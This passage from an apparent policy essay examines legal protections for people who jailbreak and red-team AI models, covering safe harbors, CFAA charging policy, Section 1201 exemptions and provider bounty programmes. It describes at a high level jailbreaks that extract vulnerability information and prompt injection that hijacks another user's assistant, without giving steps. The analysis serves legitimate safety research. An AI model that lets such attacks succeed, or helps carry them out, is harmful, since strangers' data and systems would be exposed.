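A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a researcher tells only the first company, the rest remain exposed, but publishing the method also makes it available to criminals. A year after the safe harbor proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) called for a shared system to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. It also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, with shared rules for researchers, so that a company could assess a report quickly. Finally, it called for disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbors.

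Some of this protection now exists. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if third parties bring claims. These commitments closely resemble the 2024 legal safe harbor, but they do not cover suspended accounts. They also apply only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who tests an airline's chatbot would therefore need the airline's permission, even if the company that built the underlying model had adopted the framework.

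The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave providers their own reason to want better reporting. The jailbreak that led to it had made the model identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave users very little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

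Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A scale like this might have helped officials judge in June whether they were facing an emergency. However, publishing a jailbreak can raise its official severity, because a technique gets the lowest score for ease of discovery when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the highest when it is already public. That is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but a company could use the higher score to argue that the researcher who published had behaved irresponsibly.

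### Who has to honour each protection

A tester in the United States can look to several protections, but no single one covers every kind of legal trouble.

| Protection | Who has to honour it | Whether it covers jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, in CFAA cases | Perhaps, if a jailbreak is a security flaw |
| Security research exemption | Courts, in Section 1201 cases | Only for security research, and only with permission if the model runs on someone else's servers |
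| Provider's bounty programme | The provider that runs it | Usually only the kinds it asks for |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Companies that adopt it, for their own systems | Yes, if the tester acts in good faith |

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the specialists object, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before bringing the charge.

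The policy was written for conventional security testing, and it's doubtful whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. Providers' rules suggest it isn't. OpenAI classes jailbreaks separately as "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which its rules on technical security flaws don't cover. A prosecutor could cite that classification against a researcher who claimed protection under the policy. But the classification would also weaken the case for a charge, because a provider that doesn't regard a jailbreak as a security breach can hardly call it unauthorized access.

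Tests for bias or toxic content fit the policy's definition even less well. In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to cover them expressly. HackerOne's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complained in October that it still hadn't. The department doesn't seem hostile to such research, since it had supported an exemption from Section 1201 for people testing models for bias. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the same 2022 policy rules out charges based only on a breach of terms of service, and a researcher can often test a hiring chatbot for bias without jailbreaking it, by sending it ordinary applications.

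A larger gap is that the policy doesn't stop private suits. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) points out that the policy also leaves state hacking laws in force, some of them broader than the federal one.

Courts must apply the security research exemption in private suits, but only to claims under Section 1201's ban on circumvention. It covers research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's permission. Someone who downloads a model to their own laptop could meet this condition. The exemption is less useful for commercial chatbots, the models most people use, because they run on the provider's servers. A researcher would need the provider's permission, and a provider that had given it would be unlikely to sue anyway.

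### What providers offered in 2026

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, as of August that year, no technology company had a formal programme that paid independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Such payments are now common, but mostly for jailbreaks on subjects the companies choose.

Anthropic's main bug bounty terms, updated in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic still asks people who find a jailbreak to email it enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak. It promises not to take legal action against people who research vulnerabilities under the policy, but makes this subject to its "sole determination", a condition Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. It is unclear from the terms whether the promise covers someone who emails a jailbreak. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer,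 but the AI safe harbor entry in its record of these terms is blank. Since July, Anthropic has run a separate HackerOne programme that accepts cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The public safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks in general, such as getting a model to be rude. It accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks another person's assistant, as in Case 4, if they work at least half the time. This is a sensible priority because those attacks are more likely than a rude chatbot to expose a stranger's files.

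OpenAI recruits testers privately for the most dangerous subjects. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify when a jailbreak could help someone make biological weapons, but under these terms the company also decides who tests, and perhaps whether the public learns how well the safeguards held up.

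OpenAI's wider network of outside testers raises a similar concern. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes members whom OpenAI selects and assigns to projects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have permission and are sometimes paid. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model copies artists' work or treats patients differently by race may have neither permission nor pay, and a company has less reason to look for these problems in its own models.

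### Evidence that law deters research

Longpre and colleagues based their account of how researchers are deterred on informal discussions among themselves and others in the field. Some researchers reportedly waited for someone else to try a kind of test first, or chose tamer tests, such as ones that used text instead of disturbing images. Others reportedly shared their results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish.

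This evidence can't show how common the problem is, and Longpre and colleagues admit their sample was skewed. It left out people who had avoided the work, which would make deterrence look less serious than it is. But the participants wanted companies to adopt a safe harbor, so they had a reason to emphasize bad experiences.

In the 2024 rulemaking, the Register of Copyrights was not persuaded that Section 1201 deters AI research. She found that supporters of an exemption for this research had not identified a specific project that anyone dropped because of the law. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* explains that petitioners must supply enough evidence for the Register to conclude that the ban on circumvention is hurting lawful uses, or is likely to, and general statements of anxiety did not meet that standard.

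Her finding and the researchers' complaints can both be true. A person who fears losing an account, or being sued for breach of contract, may drop a project without thinking about Section 1201. An exemption from that section wouldn't have saved Southen's account. Abandoned projects are also hard to document, since nobody publishes papers about experiments they decided not to run. Still, someone who asks for a change in the law should be able to find a few people willing to describe an abandoned project, anonymously if necessary.

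Researchers had already published many jailbreaks by 2024, so the law hadn't stopped the field, though it may have influenced which models they studied. Longpre and colleagues say most of the work was on Meta's Llama models, which people could test on their own computers without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Both were also popular and easy to use, so legal fear is only part of the explanation.

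Research on social media offers a stronger example of deterrence. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news story in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Their fear had a basis, since X had sued a research group that summer. No AI provider appears to have sued an academic for a jailbreak, but one such suit might change researchers' behaviour far more than years of vague terms of service have.

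No newer survey seems to have measured how many AI researchers have abandoned a project for legal reasons. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls companies' practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome", but it draws on the same 2024 study. A better survey would also ask people who test only downloadable models why they do so. There is good evidence that suspensions have disrupted some research, and much weaker evidence that the CFAA or Section 1201 has prevented any.

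### Criminals who claim to be researchers

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals could falsely claim its protection. For example, someone who gets a model to write malware could say they were testing the filter.

The legal safe harbor distinguishes researchers from thieves fairly well because it depends on conduct. A thief who used malware obtained through a jailbreak would have caused harm, and one who was still waiting to use it would have failed to report the flaw promptly. A thief might report the flaw as soon as the provider suspended their account, but the provider's logs would show how long they had waited and what else they had requested. The Justice Department likewise says that calling something research is "not a free pass", and gives the example of a person who finds flaws to extort the owner. Disputes over less obvious cases need an outside standard. HackerOne's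 *Safe Harbor*, a guide to protection for conventional security research, tells both sides to look to common best practices.

Longpre and colleagues argue that such a safe harbor would not enable additional misuse. That seems right for lawsuits. Providers hardly ever sue jailbreakers, so promising not to sue the honest ones would weaken deterrence very little.

This argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because providers rely heavily on suspending accounts. If a provider left an account open whenever its owner claimed to be a researcher, a criminal could make that claim and keep using the account during the investigation. The proposal offers two ways around this. Universities and nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, and each institution would answer for misuse of its keys. Alternatively, the provider could keep suspending suspicious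 accounts immediately but offer a fair and prompt appeal. A criminal would gain almost nothing from appealing, since the account would stay closed in the meantime. An appeal would also help independent researchers like Southen, who have no university to vouch for them.

Neither arrangement solves the problem of very dangerous answers. To prove that a jailbreak works, a tester may have to obtain the material the guardrail was supposed to withhold, and they will still know it after reporting the flaw. A provider can reasonably insist on choosing who tests its guardrails on biological weapons, as OpenAI does. The same restriction would make little sense for research on whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish.

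### Protection if jailbreaking is not a crime

Peter Henderson, who thinks it is "a stretch" to call jailbreaking hacking, is one of Longpre's co-authors. His view is consistent with supporting protection for researchers. If Case 1 is only a breach of contract, the provider can still close the researcher's account and sue over its terms, and these are the risks with the best evidence. The most useful promises would then be a waiver of the terms and a right to appeal a suspension.

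Until a court settles the question, a provider's promise not to sue under the CFAA would have some value, because the provider could otherwise threaten a claim it would probably lose. The promise would matter more for research that goes beyond Case 1. A tester who tries to make an airline's chatbot reveal bookings may see a stranger's itinerary, which could be unauthorized access under most readings of the statute. The requirement to stop, report and delete gives the tester a way to avoid a claim and also protects the stranger.

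If Congress or the courts made ordinary jailbreaking a crime, companies' voluntary promises would be a poor substitute for a defence in the statute. Anthropic's terms let it change its policy at any time, though the old version still covers flaws a researcher has already disclosed. A company with weak guardrails could decline to make any promise, even though its model might most need testing.
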